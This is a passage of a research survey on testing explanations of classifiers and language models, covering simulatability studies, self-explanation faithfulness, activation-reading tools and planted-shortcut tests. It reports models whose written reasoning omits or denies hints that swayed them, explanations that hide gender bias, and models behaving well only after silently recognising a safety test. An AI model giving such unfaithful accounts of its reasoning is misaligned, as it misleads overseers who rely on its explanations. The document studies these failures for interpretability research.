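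Correcting for explanations that leak the answer can reverse a ranking. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the observer predicted 92.3% of one model's answers from its explanations, compared with 90.1% of people's answers from theirs. After the correction, the model scored −1.3 points and people scored +14.7. About 85% of the human explanations on this dataset also leaked the answer, and it is hard to give good reasons for an answer without hinting at it, so leaking is not a fault in itself.

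The adjusted score still rewards some leakage. In the example above, an explanation consisting only of the word "positive" or "negative" would score the same +0.30 in the leaking group as a detailed one. A counterfactual test avoids this problem if observers see the original label in both conditions, because repeating the label then can't raise the score.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the least helpful explanations when observers always knew its original answer, but the highest gain in its family when the researchers hid that answer in the condition without explanations. The model chose the same answer for almost every case in a dataset, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others.

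People may also give higher ratings to explanations that leak the answer. Hase and colleagues collected 902 ratings from online workers and found that leakage was the best predictor of a high rating. The ratings did not correlate well with the adjusted score, which is another reason not to treat crowd ratings, such as those for CB-LLM, as evidence of faithfulness.

### An experiment with students

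Hase and Bansal ran the first experiment designed to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a classifier's output. They recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected 2,166 predictions. One classifier labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000.

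The comparison covered five methods. LIME listed the most important words or features with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, such as "if 'bittersweet' is present, the label will almost certainly be positive". The decision-boundary method showed a series of edits that ended in a different label. The prototype method showed the most similar example from a stored set. The composite method combined the other four.

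In the forward test, students studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the labels of new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the labels of edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction.

Students could have done well by judging the reviews themselves and ignoring the classifier. The film classifier was right 81% of the time, so a perfect judge of sentiment would have matched it on 81% of ordinary reviews. Hase and Bansal therefore selected equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so that this strategy would match the classifier only 50% of the time. They also required students to answer every question, so that a method couldn't score higher because students skipped the hard ones.

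The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points. Without explanations, students averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on the census data.

| Method | Film reviews | Census data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's improvement on the census data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, only the prototype method had a significant effect, a gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Two of the 20 results were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. The prototype method is also a separate classifier that explains itself, so its score partly reflects how predictable that classifier is.

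Explanations of text classifiers may still be useful despite these results. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on film reviews runs from about −9 to +11 points, which includes both useful gains and harmful losses. The study would have needed roughly seven times as many responses to distinguish the prototype method's 3.7-point effect from zero. In the forward test, students also saw the examples a second time, so some of any improvement could come from extra study. The study could have measured this with a group that saw the examples twice without explanations.

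In one example, explanations from Anchor and LIME failed to indicate how an edit would change the classifier's label. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and students had to predict its label after an edit that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. Anchor's rule covered only sentences containing "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited sentence. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which suggested that the label would stay the same, but it became negative. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

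Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME had the highest average rating in both domains, but there was no evidence that people predicted better after reading explanations they had rated highly. Asking users whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it improves their predictions.

### Helping people decide

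The five methods did not include concept bottleneck models (CBMs). In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested CBMs with 705 people, who had to decide whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. They measured how often people made the correct decision, not how often people predicted the model's output.

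The CBMs used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly.

| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

People were more accurate with concepts than with no support, but the overall advantage of concepts over the label alone was not statistically significant in either study. The combined accuracy of person and model was only slightly higher than the model's own 80%. The benefit was clearest on emails the model misclassified, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

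About a third of the participants who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised that group's accuracy on birds to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the label alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining participants may have been more motivated, though they doubt this explains the whole difference. The other groups still included their less motivated members, so the comparison was no longer between randomly assigned groups.

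Making the right decision and predicting the model's output can require opposite answers. Suppose the restaurant classifier labels the sarcastic review "Lovely, another hour's wait for cold soup" as positive. A person deciding whether the customer was happy should answer "negative", but a person predicting the classifier should answer "positive". Someone can therefore correct a model's mistakes without knowing why it makes them, or know exactly how a fraud classifier works and still be unsure whether an email is fraudulent. For this reason, we can't infer from the 83% how well participants would have predicted the CBM.

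### Self-explanations from 18 models

The largest recent simulatability study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, covers 18 language models that explain their own predictions, drawn from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers converted records from seven datasets into short descriptions and asked each model a yes-or-no question about them, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave.

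For each description, the researchers found another real record that differed in at most two features, and took 1,000 such pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in total. Five other language models acted as observers. They received the first description, the explained model's answer to it, and the second description. They then predicted the explained model's answer to the second description, once without its explanation and once with it.

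The average plain gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points across the explained models, and the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B had the highest normalized gain, with observers' accuracy rising from 70.4% to 81.2%. Observers reached a higher accuracy for Gemini 3 Flash, 82.4%, but they started at 74.6%, so the normalized gain was 30.8%.

The normalized gain varied widely by task, averaging 42.8% on diabetes records but 6.0% on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For Gemma 3 12B, it was −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted the model's answers more accurately without its explanations.

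For 5% to 15% of pairs, depending on the model, all five observers were wrong after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading. This label may be too strong in some cases, because the definition doesn't require that any observer was right without the explanation. Some errors are also unavoidable, since the explained model's own answers vary from run to run. But an observer who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 77.8%, more than twice the measured 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only some of the errors.

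The explanations the Qwen 3 models wrote for users helped observers more than the models' raw reasoning did, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning 722.

### Explanations written by another model

A sensible explanation might help an observer even if a different model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and excluded observers related to the model that wrote the explanation. The table shows the normalized gains.

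| Explained family | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | +4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | +2.7 |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its answers better than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. The researchers conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, whereas Claude mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The observers then had to predict GPT-5.2's answer for a second record, in which the employee had more education and had been at the company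 longer. All five predicted it correctly when given GPT-5.2's explanation and incorrectly when given Claude's.

However, the other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Even for GPT-5, the 4.3-point advantage in normalized gain amounts to only about one extra correct prediction in a hundred. Observers could therefore have learned most of what they did from a model whose only information about the explained model was its answer.

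The advantage may also come from the model's general habits rather than insight into the particular prediction. A model that usually gives great weight to time at a company may also tend to write about it, so its explanation would match its behaviour without any introspection. Researchers could test this by asking the model how it judges employees in general, without showing it a record, and giving observers that description instead. If observers predicted equally well, the result would show that the model can describe its habits, but not necessarily how it reached a particular decision.

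### Evidence of omitted reasons

Other research has looked for influences that self-explanations leave out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) summarises a study in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added text to prompts to suggest a particular answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. Later work found that reasoning models sometimes denied having seen a hint that had influenced them.

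A model's denial that it used a planted hint is clearer evidence of unfaithfulness than silence about the hint, because every explanation leaves something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The test is also becoming less informative because newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer affected answers to examine.

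In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary features of a question instead of planted hints. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials, and its explanations mentioned skills, character and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, 70% of the time. An observer who believed the explanations would have predicted that the model would prefer the 26-year-old both times.

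To measure this across many questions, Matton and colleagues had a language model identify the concepts in each question and edit them one at a time. A concept's effect is how much the distribution of answers shifts after the edit. They compared these effects with how often the explanations cited each concept as a reason:

faithfulness = correlation(measured effects, citation rates)

Suppose the effects of food, service and price on a restaurant classifier are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, and its explanations cite them 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. The correlation is only 0.28, mainly because the explanations rarely mention service. However, the correlation ignores how high the citation rates are overall. Rates of 8%, 6% and 1% would give a correlation of 1, although most explanations would mention none of the three.

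On questions about social bias, the method found that explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of the models' safety measures. It also found that some explanations hid social bias, and that some explanations of medical answers misrepresented which evidence had affected the answer.

Studies disagree on whether larger models give more faithful explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that faithfulness improved with size, while Matton and colleagues found the opposite. In its own tests, faithfulness improved steadily from the smallest to the largest Qwen 3 model but showed no clear trend among commercial models. The studies probably disagree in part because they used different tests and ranges of models, as did the studies of models that write counterfactuals for their own predictions.

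### How the test inputs change the verdict

An explanation can be right about most features but omit one that matters. Suppose a hiring model's explanations describe the effect of skills correctly but never mention gender. Seeing the explanation for one applicant might raise observers' accuracy in predicting the model's decision on a second from 70% to 82% when the second has different skills, but lower it from 60% to 30% when only the gender changes.

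With the same model and explanations, overall accuracy rises from 69% to 76.8% (a normalized gain of +25%) if 90% of the test pairs change skills, but falls from 65% to 56% (a normalized gain of −26%) if half the pairs change gender. The average gain can therefore be positive even when the model has a serious hidden bias, which may be why the studies above seem to disagree more than they do.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues for using real records because edits can produce implausible cases. When the researchers applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records made no medical sense. Editing one concept at a time also can't test whether an explanation describes how two concepts interact. But real records that differ only in gender may be too rare for a random sample to reveal a bias.

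The distance between the two inputs also matters. For Qwen 3 32B, the normalized gain fell steadily as the researchers allowed more features to differ. If the second input is too different, observers have to guess what else the model knows. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and gives their weights as the explanation. Observers can't use that explanation to answer the next question, whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't give the bill's weight.

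Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared ways of writing the follow-up question. They used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, with explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Language models wrote some of the follow-up questions, and others made a specific change to the original, such as turning "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" Explanations improved predictions by both people and language models, but no type of question consistently produced the largest gain. Replacing a key term usually produced the largest gain for the weaker of the two language models making predictions, while changing words such as "all" and "some" produced one of the largest gains for the stronger model.

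Researchers should therefore choose the test inputs before they see the explanations and report the gain for each kind of change. For the hiring model, they should use a random sample of applicants to measure the average gain, plus a separate set of pairs of applicants who differ only in gender, race or age.

### Whether a language model can replace a human observer

Testing explanations on language models instead of people allows much larger tests, but the results don't transfer directly to people. Hase and colleagues trained T5, a small language model, to predict the explained model's answers, then had three of the researchers make the same predictions on 600 examples. People and T5 agreed fairly well on which explanations leaked the answer (rank correlation 0.53), but less on which explanations helped (0.29). Of the 159 explanations that helped T5, only 50 helped the human observer, often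 because people could already guess the answer from the question.

Training the observer also risks teaching it to use quirks that mean nothing to a human reader, such as a model's tendency to write longer explanations when it answers "yes". Observers that have not been trained on the explained model's outputs, like those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are less likely to use such quirks.

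The gain also depends on how capable the observer is. In that study, explanations improved Qwen 3 32B from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 79.4% to 84.2%, a normalized gain of 23%. The five observers mostly agreed on which models had the more helpful explanations, so the ranking of models is more reliable than the size of any gain.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern, with average gains of about 31 percentage points for the weaker observer and 15 for the stronger one. On one type of question, however, the weaker observer was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations. This is worse than chance, probably because observers could decline to answer and the score counted this as an error. Part of the gain may therefore come from observers answering more questions rather than answering them better. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by requiring an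 answer every time.

A language model is a reasonable observer for comparing many explanations and discarding those that don't help it predict the classifier. A claim that explanations help restaurant managers predict the classifier still requires testing a sample of managers.

### Why prediction is not the same as faithfulness

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. An explanation that doesn't help may therefore be unfaithful, but the observer may also be unable to use it. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples when they had to make predictions.

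An explanation can also help observers predict a model's answers for reasons unrelated to whether the explanation is true. When the explained model's answer stayed the same, the five model observers wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Any text that argues for the original answer might make observers less likely to expect a change, whether or not it gives the real reasons. This may be part of why explanations from other models helped so much.

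False explanations can even produce large gains if the true and stated reasons predict the same label on most test inputs. Suppose the restaurant classifier relies only on food, but its explanations cite the service. If food and service are both good or both bad in 80% of reviews, an observer who believes the explanations will predict 80% of the labels correctly. If observers get 70% right without explanations, the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%, close to the best result among the 18 models. The observer would always be wrong on the remaining 20% of reviews, where only the food or only the service is good.

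## Explanations read from a model's internal activations

If a restaurant classifier relies on food but its explanations mention the service, examining the network's activations might expose the mismatch. An activation is a long list of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but three newer tools turn such lists into words: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders.

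### What each tool reports

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes a strength z for every feature, and the function σ sets most of them to 0. In the common TopK version, only the k largest remain. The decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to rebuild the activation. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible. Nobody chooses the features in advance, so this is a form of unsupervised concept discovery. A language model usually names each feature afterward from the texts where that feature is strongest. At the last word of "The food was excellent but the service was slow", an SAE might give "restaurant reviews" a strength of 6.1, "delays" 4.8 and "praise followed by criticism" 2.3.

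An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained several on about a million examples, in which the oracle had to answer questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, or predict the words before or after those that produced the activations. To use an oracle, a researcher runs the classifier on the review, copies its activations into the oracle's prompt and adds a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The oracle might answer "yes" without receiving the review itself. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrongly and don't indicate when they are unsure.

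A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), pairs a model that writes the description with another that rebuilds the activation from it. As Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody can check a description directly, so training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction. For the restaurant review, the description might be "a customer praises the food, then complains about slow service". A good reconstruction shows that the description contains useful information, but not that every phrase in it is true.

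None of these outputs gives the reason for the label, and anyone who had read the review could have written them.

### Comparing concepts found in text classifiers

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, adapted SAEs to classifiers. Their version, ClassifSAE, uses the activation at the position from which the model predicts the label. A small classifier is trained with the SAE to reproduce the model's labels from a subset of the features, which pushes the relevant features into that subset. A penalty discourages features from being active on more than 10% of texts.

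They compared ClassifSAE with an ordinary TopK SAE and three earlier methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) separates activations into statistically independent parts. The version of ConceptSHAP used here finds its own concepts, and HI-Concept trains its concepts to have a large effect on the model's output. Each method looked for 20 concepts in each of seven language models, which had 110 million to 8 billion parameters. The four datasets covered news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and tweet sentiment.

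The table averages the published results over the seven models. "Label kept" is how often the model's label stays the same when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. "Label flips" is how often removing a concept changes the label, counting only texts in which the concept is active. Without that restriction, a concept that is active in 2% of reviews and decisive in half of those would score only 1%. "Similarity" is how alike the texts that activate the same concept are, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. It is given in standard deviations, and 0 means the texts are no more alike than random pairs from the dataset.

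| Method | Label kept | Label flips | Similarity | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 31.9% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 50.5% |
| TopK SAE | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30.1% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9.3% |

HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effect on the label, as one would expect from its training, but not on every model. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, removing a concept changed 17.6% of labels with ClassifSAE and 7.3% with HI-Concept. Training on that model's news activations took 14 minutes for ClassifSAE and 84 minutes for HI-Concept.

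The similarity scores are harder to interpret. A concept active in every text must score about 0 because its texts are the whole dataset, so penalizing frequent features gives ClassifSAE an advantage. A concept active in all sports articles and no others would score well, although it only repeats the label. Le Bail and colleagues show examples of finer distinctions, such as separate concepts for technology companies and cybersecurity, but comparing texts within each label would be a stronger test.

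A high flip rate shows that the model uses a direction in its activations, which is evidence of faithfulness that the similarity score can't provide. But it doesn't show that deleting the praise from a restaurant review would have the same effect as deleting the "praises the food" direction. Pairs of texts that differ in one concept, like those in CEBaB and LIBERTy, could test this.

### Whether a description adds anything to the text

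*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether descriptions of activations contain anything that the input text does not. It tests two forerunners of activation oracles on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. One method trains a model to answer questions about activations, and the other inserts an activation into a copy of the model without that training. The control is the same model given the original text and no activations.

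With Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model and the text-only control each answered 64% of the questions correctly. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 68% and the trained model 61%. The untrained method scored only 38% and 27%, respectively. High accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a method reads anything from the activations beyond the input.

Another experiment showed how a method could succeed by recovering the input text. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. On the currency questions, this matched the 79% that the trained method achieved with the activations.

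The researchers then taught a model facts about invented people and asked the describing model, which had not learned them, to read the facts from the first model's activations. It named the right country for 72% of people when the countries fitted their names. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%, so most of the earlier success probably came from guessing based on names. In a reversed test, only the describing model had learned the facts, and it gave the favourite food it had learned 45% of the time when describing the other model's activations.

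Activation oracles have done somewhat better. On their own version of the shuffled test, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles for open-weight models named about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 named 35%. Oracles also identified 21% of the secret words that models had learned to hint at but never say, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. The prompts contained none of these words, so activations can convey information that the text does not.

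Poorly designed tests can hide an oracle's successes. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports an oracle that scored 50% on a yes-or-no task because it almost always answered "no". It still usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an ROC-AUC of 0.83. On another task, explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given one activation and 2.10 when given the last 50, which was better than the original model did with the full text.

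The most important baseline for these tools is therefore a reader who has the same text but no access to the activations. Suppose an observer predicts the restaurant classifier's labels for 500 edited reviews. It gets 300 right by always guessing the more common label, and 410 right when given the original review, its label, the edit and an NLA's description. If the same observer gets 405 right without the description, then the description accounts for 5 of the 110 correct predictions gained over guessing.

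### CHIVE

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?*, using a system called CHIVE. The study covers language-model behaviour in general, not only classification, and most of its prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.

CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model flags unexpected behaviour. The investigator tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each one. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation, but the reference answers are the measured changes in the behaviour's frequency, not the explanation.

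The researchers turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out the cases in between, which were more likely to be affected by sampling noise.

A predictor model received the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the conversation alone or with up to five calls to one of the three tools. It could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. The table shows the chance that the predictor gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, based on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

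| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for claims about Qwen3 8B. For Gemma, allowing Opus two or ten tool calls instead of five also made no difference. The main test used only claims that had passed filters for a clear cause, a repeatable result and a single change to the prompt, but the tools didn't help on the unfiltered set of 4,433 claims either.

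The self-explanations of untrained models also failed to help observers, contrary to the findings of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. However, CHIVE looks for mistakes and odd behaviour in open-ended conversations, while a restaurant classifier's task is closer to the yes-or-no decisions in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. CHIVE's result is therefore weaker evidence against self-explanations for such a classifier.

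### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The NLA changed Opus's answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly to "the edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the outputs describe what is present but not what causes what. In a subset of 479 true claims, the NLA's descriptions stated the causal link for only three. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the text-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001. The predictor could already find most of this information in the conversation.

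Some descriptions were misleading. When a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

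The same problem would arise with the restaurant review, since features for praise of the food and for slow service could both be active regardless of which one the classifier relied on.

This also helps explain why the tools had done well on models with planted secrets. A secret word shows up in the activations but not in the prompt, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is normally part of the prompt and surrounded by other plausible causes. The experiment can't show whether the activations lack the causal link or contain it in a form that current tools can't extract.

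### Does the test favour methods based on inputs and outputs?

In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the post that presents the results, the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run the model could answer CHIVE's questions by making the edit, and that Anthropic mostly uses tools that read activations where no correct answer is available. One author adds in a comment that the test's design favours methods based on inputs and outputs. Reading activations should be most useful where those methods struggle, such as when a model behaves well only because it has silently recognised a safety test. Even so, the author considers CHIVE a fair test that the tools could have passed, and became less confident in them as a result.

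How CHIVE finds causes may add to this advantage. The investigator works only with prompts and responses, so CHIVE's claims are unlikely to include causes that someone would suspect only after looking at the activations.

The objection is weaker for text classifiers, however, because a researcher can usually test an explanation directly and easily by editing a review and running the classifier again. Activation tools might be more useful for properties that are hard to edit cleanly, such as signs of the writer's age spread across a whole review, but CHIVE provides no evidence that they are.

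Another defence of the tools is that they suggest hypotheses for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each for five possible causes, repeating the request ten times. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts. Four cases are too few to settle the question, and the descriptions may have contained hints because the people who wrote them already knew the causes. But a claim that a tool finds new hypotheses needs to be tested against a capable model that has only the text, just as a claim that it improves predictions does.

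## Checking that the scores can be trusted

Even a comparison that treats every explanation method equally can rank them wrongly if its measure is faulty. Researchers can test a measure before relying on it by applying it to explanations whose quality they already know.

### Making an explanation more random

The simplest test replaces more and more of an explanation with random content, which should make its score steadily worse. For the restaurant classifier, a researcher could list the three words that an attribution ranks highest in each review, then replace one, two and finally all three words on the list with random ones. Each time, the researcher would delete the listed words from the review and measure how far the probability of the predicted label falls. If it falls by 0.48 with the original list and by 0.37, 0.26 and 0.15 as more words are replaced, the score depends on which words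 are in the explanation. If the fall stays near 0.48, the score depends on something else, such as the number of words deleted.

Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) ran this test on measures for concept explanations of an image classifier. They started with a perfect explanation of the classifier's final layer. That layer is a weighted sum, and the explanation consists of its weights, written as concepts and their importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well.

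Their own measure, SURF, uses the simple weighted sum described earlier. It reports the average error in the raw label scores and an error in the probabilities:

probability error = ½ Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the classifier's probability for label i, and p̂ᵢ is the probability implied by the explanation. If the restaurant classifier gives 0.90 and 0.10 and the explanation implies 0.60 and 0.40, the error is (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30, even though both give the same label. The table shows this error under SURF's weighted sum and under two earlier rules, averaged over ten random seeds.

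| Rule for turning the explanation into a prediction | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF's weighted sum | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Rebuild the activations from the concepts | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| Rebuild them with an extra trained network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

The second rule does not use the importances, so an explanation with random importances gets a perfect score. The explanation with no true content scores best under the third rule, probably because the extra network, which has about a million parameters, learns to compensate for the random concepts.

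SURF gives the perfect explanation an error of zero by design, because its rule has the same form as the final layer. The rise in its error when the importances become random is the informative result. The probability error is then close to its maximum, but the raw-score error still differs between the two random versions, at 2.70 and 3.17. All the evidence comes from image models, and SURF applies only to the final layer. A fine-tuned text encoder also ends in a weighted sum, so researchers could repeat the test on one before using SURF on text.

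The experiment also shows a weakness in a more familiar measure, the percentage of images for which the explanation leads to the same label as the classifier. Explanations with random importances still scored 97.5%. Kumar and Ahuja then tested published explanation methods. One scored 98.9% on label agreement with a probability error of 0.628, while the method with the lowest probability error, a sparse autoencoder, scored 99.2% with an error of 0.195. Label agreement barely distinguished either method from random importances.

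A measure can pass the random control even if it doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects the classifier's actual reasons. For example, agreement with words that people marked would pass, because random words match the markings less often, but it measures plausibility. To check a measure or a method against those reasons, researchers need a classifier whose reasons they know.

### Planting a shortcut

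One way to get such a classifier is to train it on data with a shortcut, a simple rule that gives away the label. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed this into a protocol with six steps:

1. Choose a rule, such as "a text containing this invented word is negative".
2. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the word, set their labels by the rule, and add them to the training data. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
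3. Train one model on the mixed data and an identical one on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary texts.
4. Run both models on the shortcut test set. The first should get nearly every label right, and the second should do no better than chance.
5. Have each attribution method rank the words in those texts for the first model.
6. Check how close to the top each method ranks the inserted words.

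We know the answer because of the fourth step. If the second model could predict the labels, the texts would contain other clues, and the first model might be using those instead.

Bastings and colleagues tried three kinds of rule. In the first, a single invented word set the label. In the second, that word counted only if another word was also present. In the third, the order of two words set the label. For the two-word rules, they also added single words to ordinary texts so that the words would not look out of place. They trained BERT and LSTM models on short film-review sentences, long film reviews and toxic comments. Models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the shortcut labels right, compared with 50% for models trained without it, and their average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

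The main measure is precision, the share of the inserted words that a method ranks at the top. Suppose "zig" before "zag" means "negative", and the review becomes "The food zig was excellent but zag the service was slow". A method that ranks "zig" first, "excellent" second and "zag" sixth has a precision of 0.5, because only one of its top two words was inserted. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a reader must go to find all the inserted words, which here is six places.

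The table averages the published precision over the three datasets. For integrated gradients, it uses the baseline that did best for each model, which slightly favours that method.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
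| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients. A gradient contains many numbers for each word, and the methods differ only in whether they take the norm (vector length) of those numbers or their average. For BERT, this choice alone changes the precision on two-word rules from 0.97 to 0.42, so "gradients" is too vague a name for a reference method.

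No method is best for both models. Gradient × input, which multiplies each word's gradient by the numbers that represent the word, finds every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but fewer than half of those in BERT. LIME finds almost all of the single-word shortcuts in BERT but misses a quarter of the words in the two-word rules, so testing only the simplest rule would have been misleading.

LIME's results here look much better than in the ICE experiments, where its word selections never significantly beat random ones on long film reviews. But a planted word decides the label by itself, whereas an ordinary review contains many words that each matter a little. A method can find a dominant word and still rank weak influences badly, so planting a shortcut mainly tests whether a method would catch a serious fault in the training data. Bastings and colleagues also used a single training run for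 each result and did not include SHAP.

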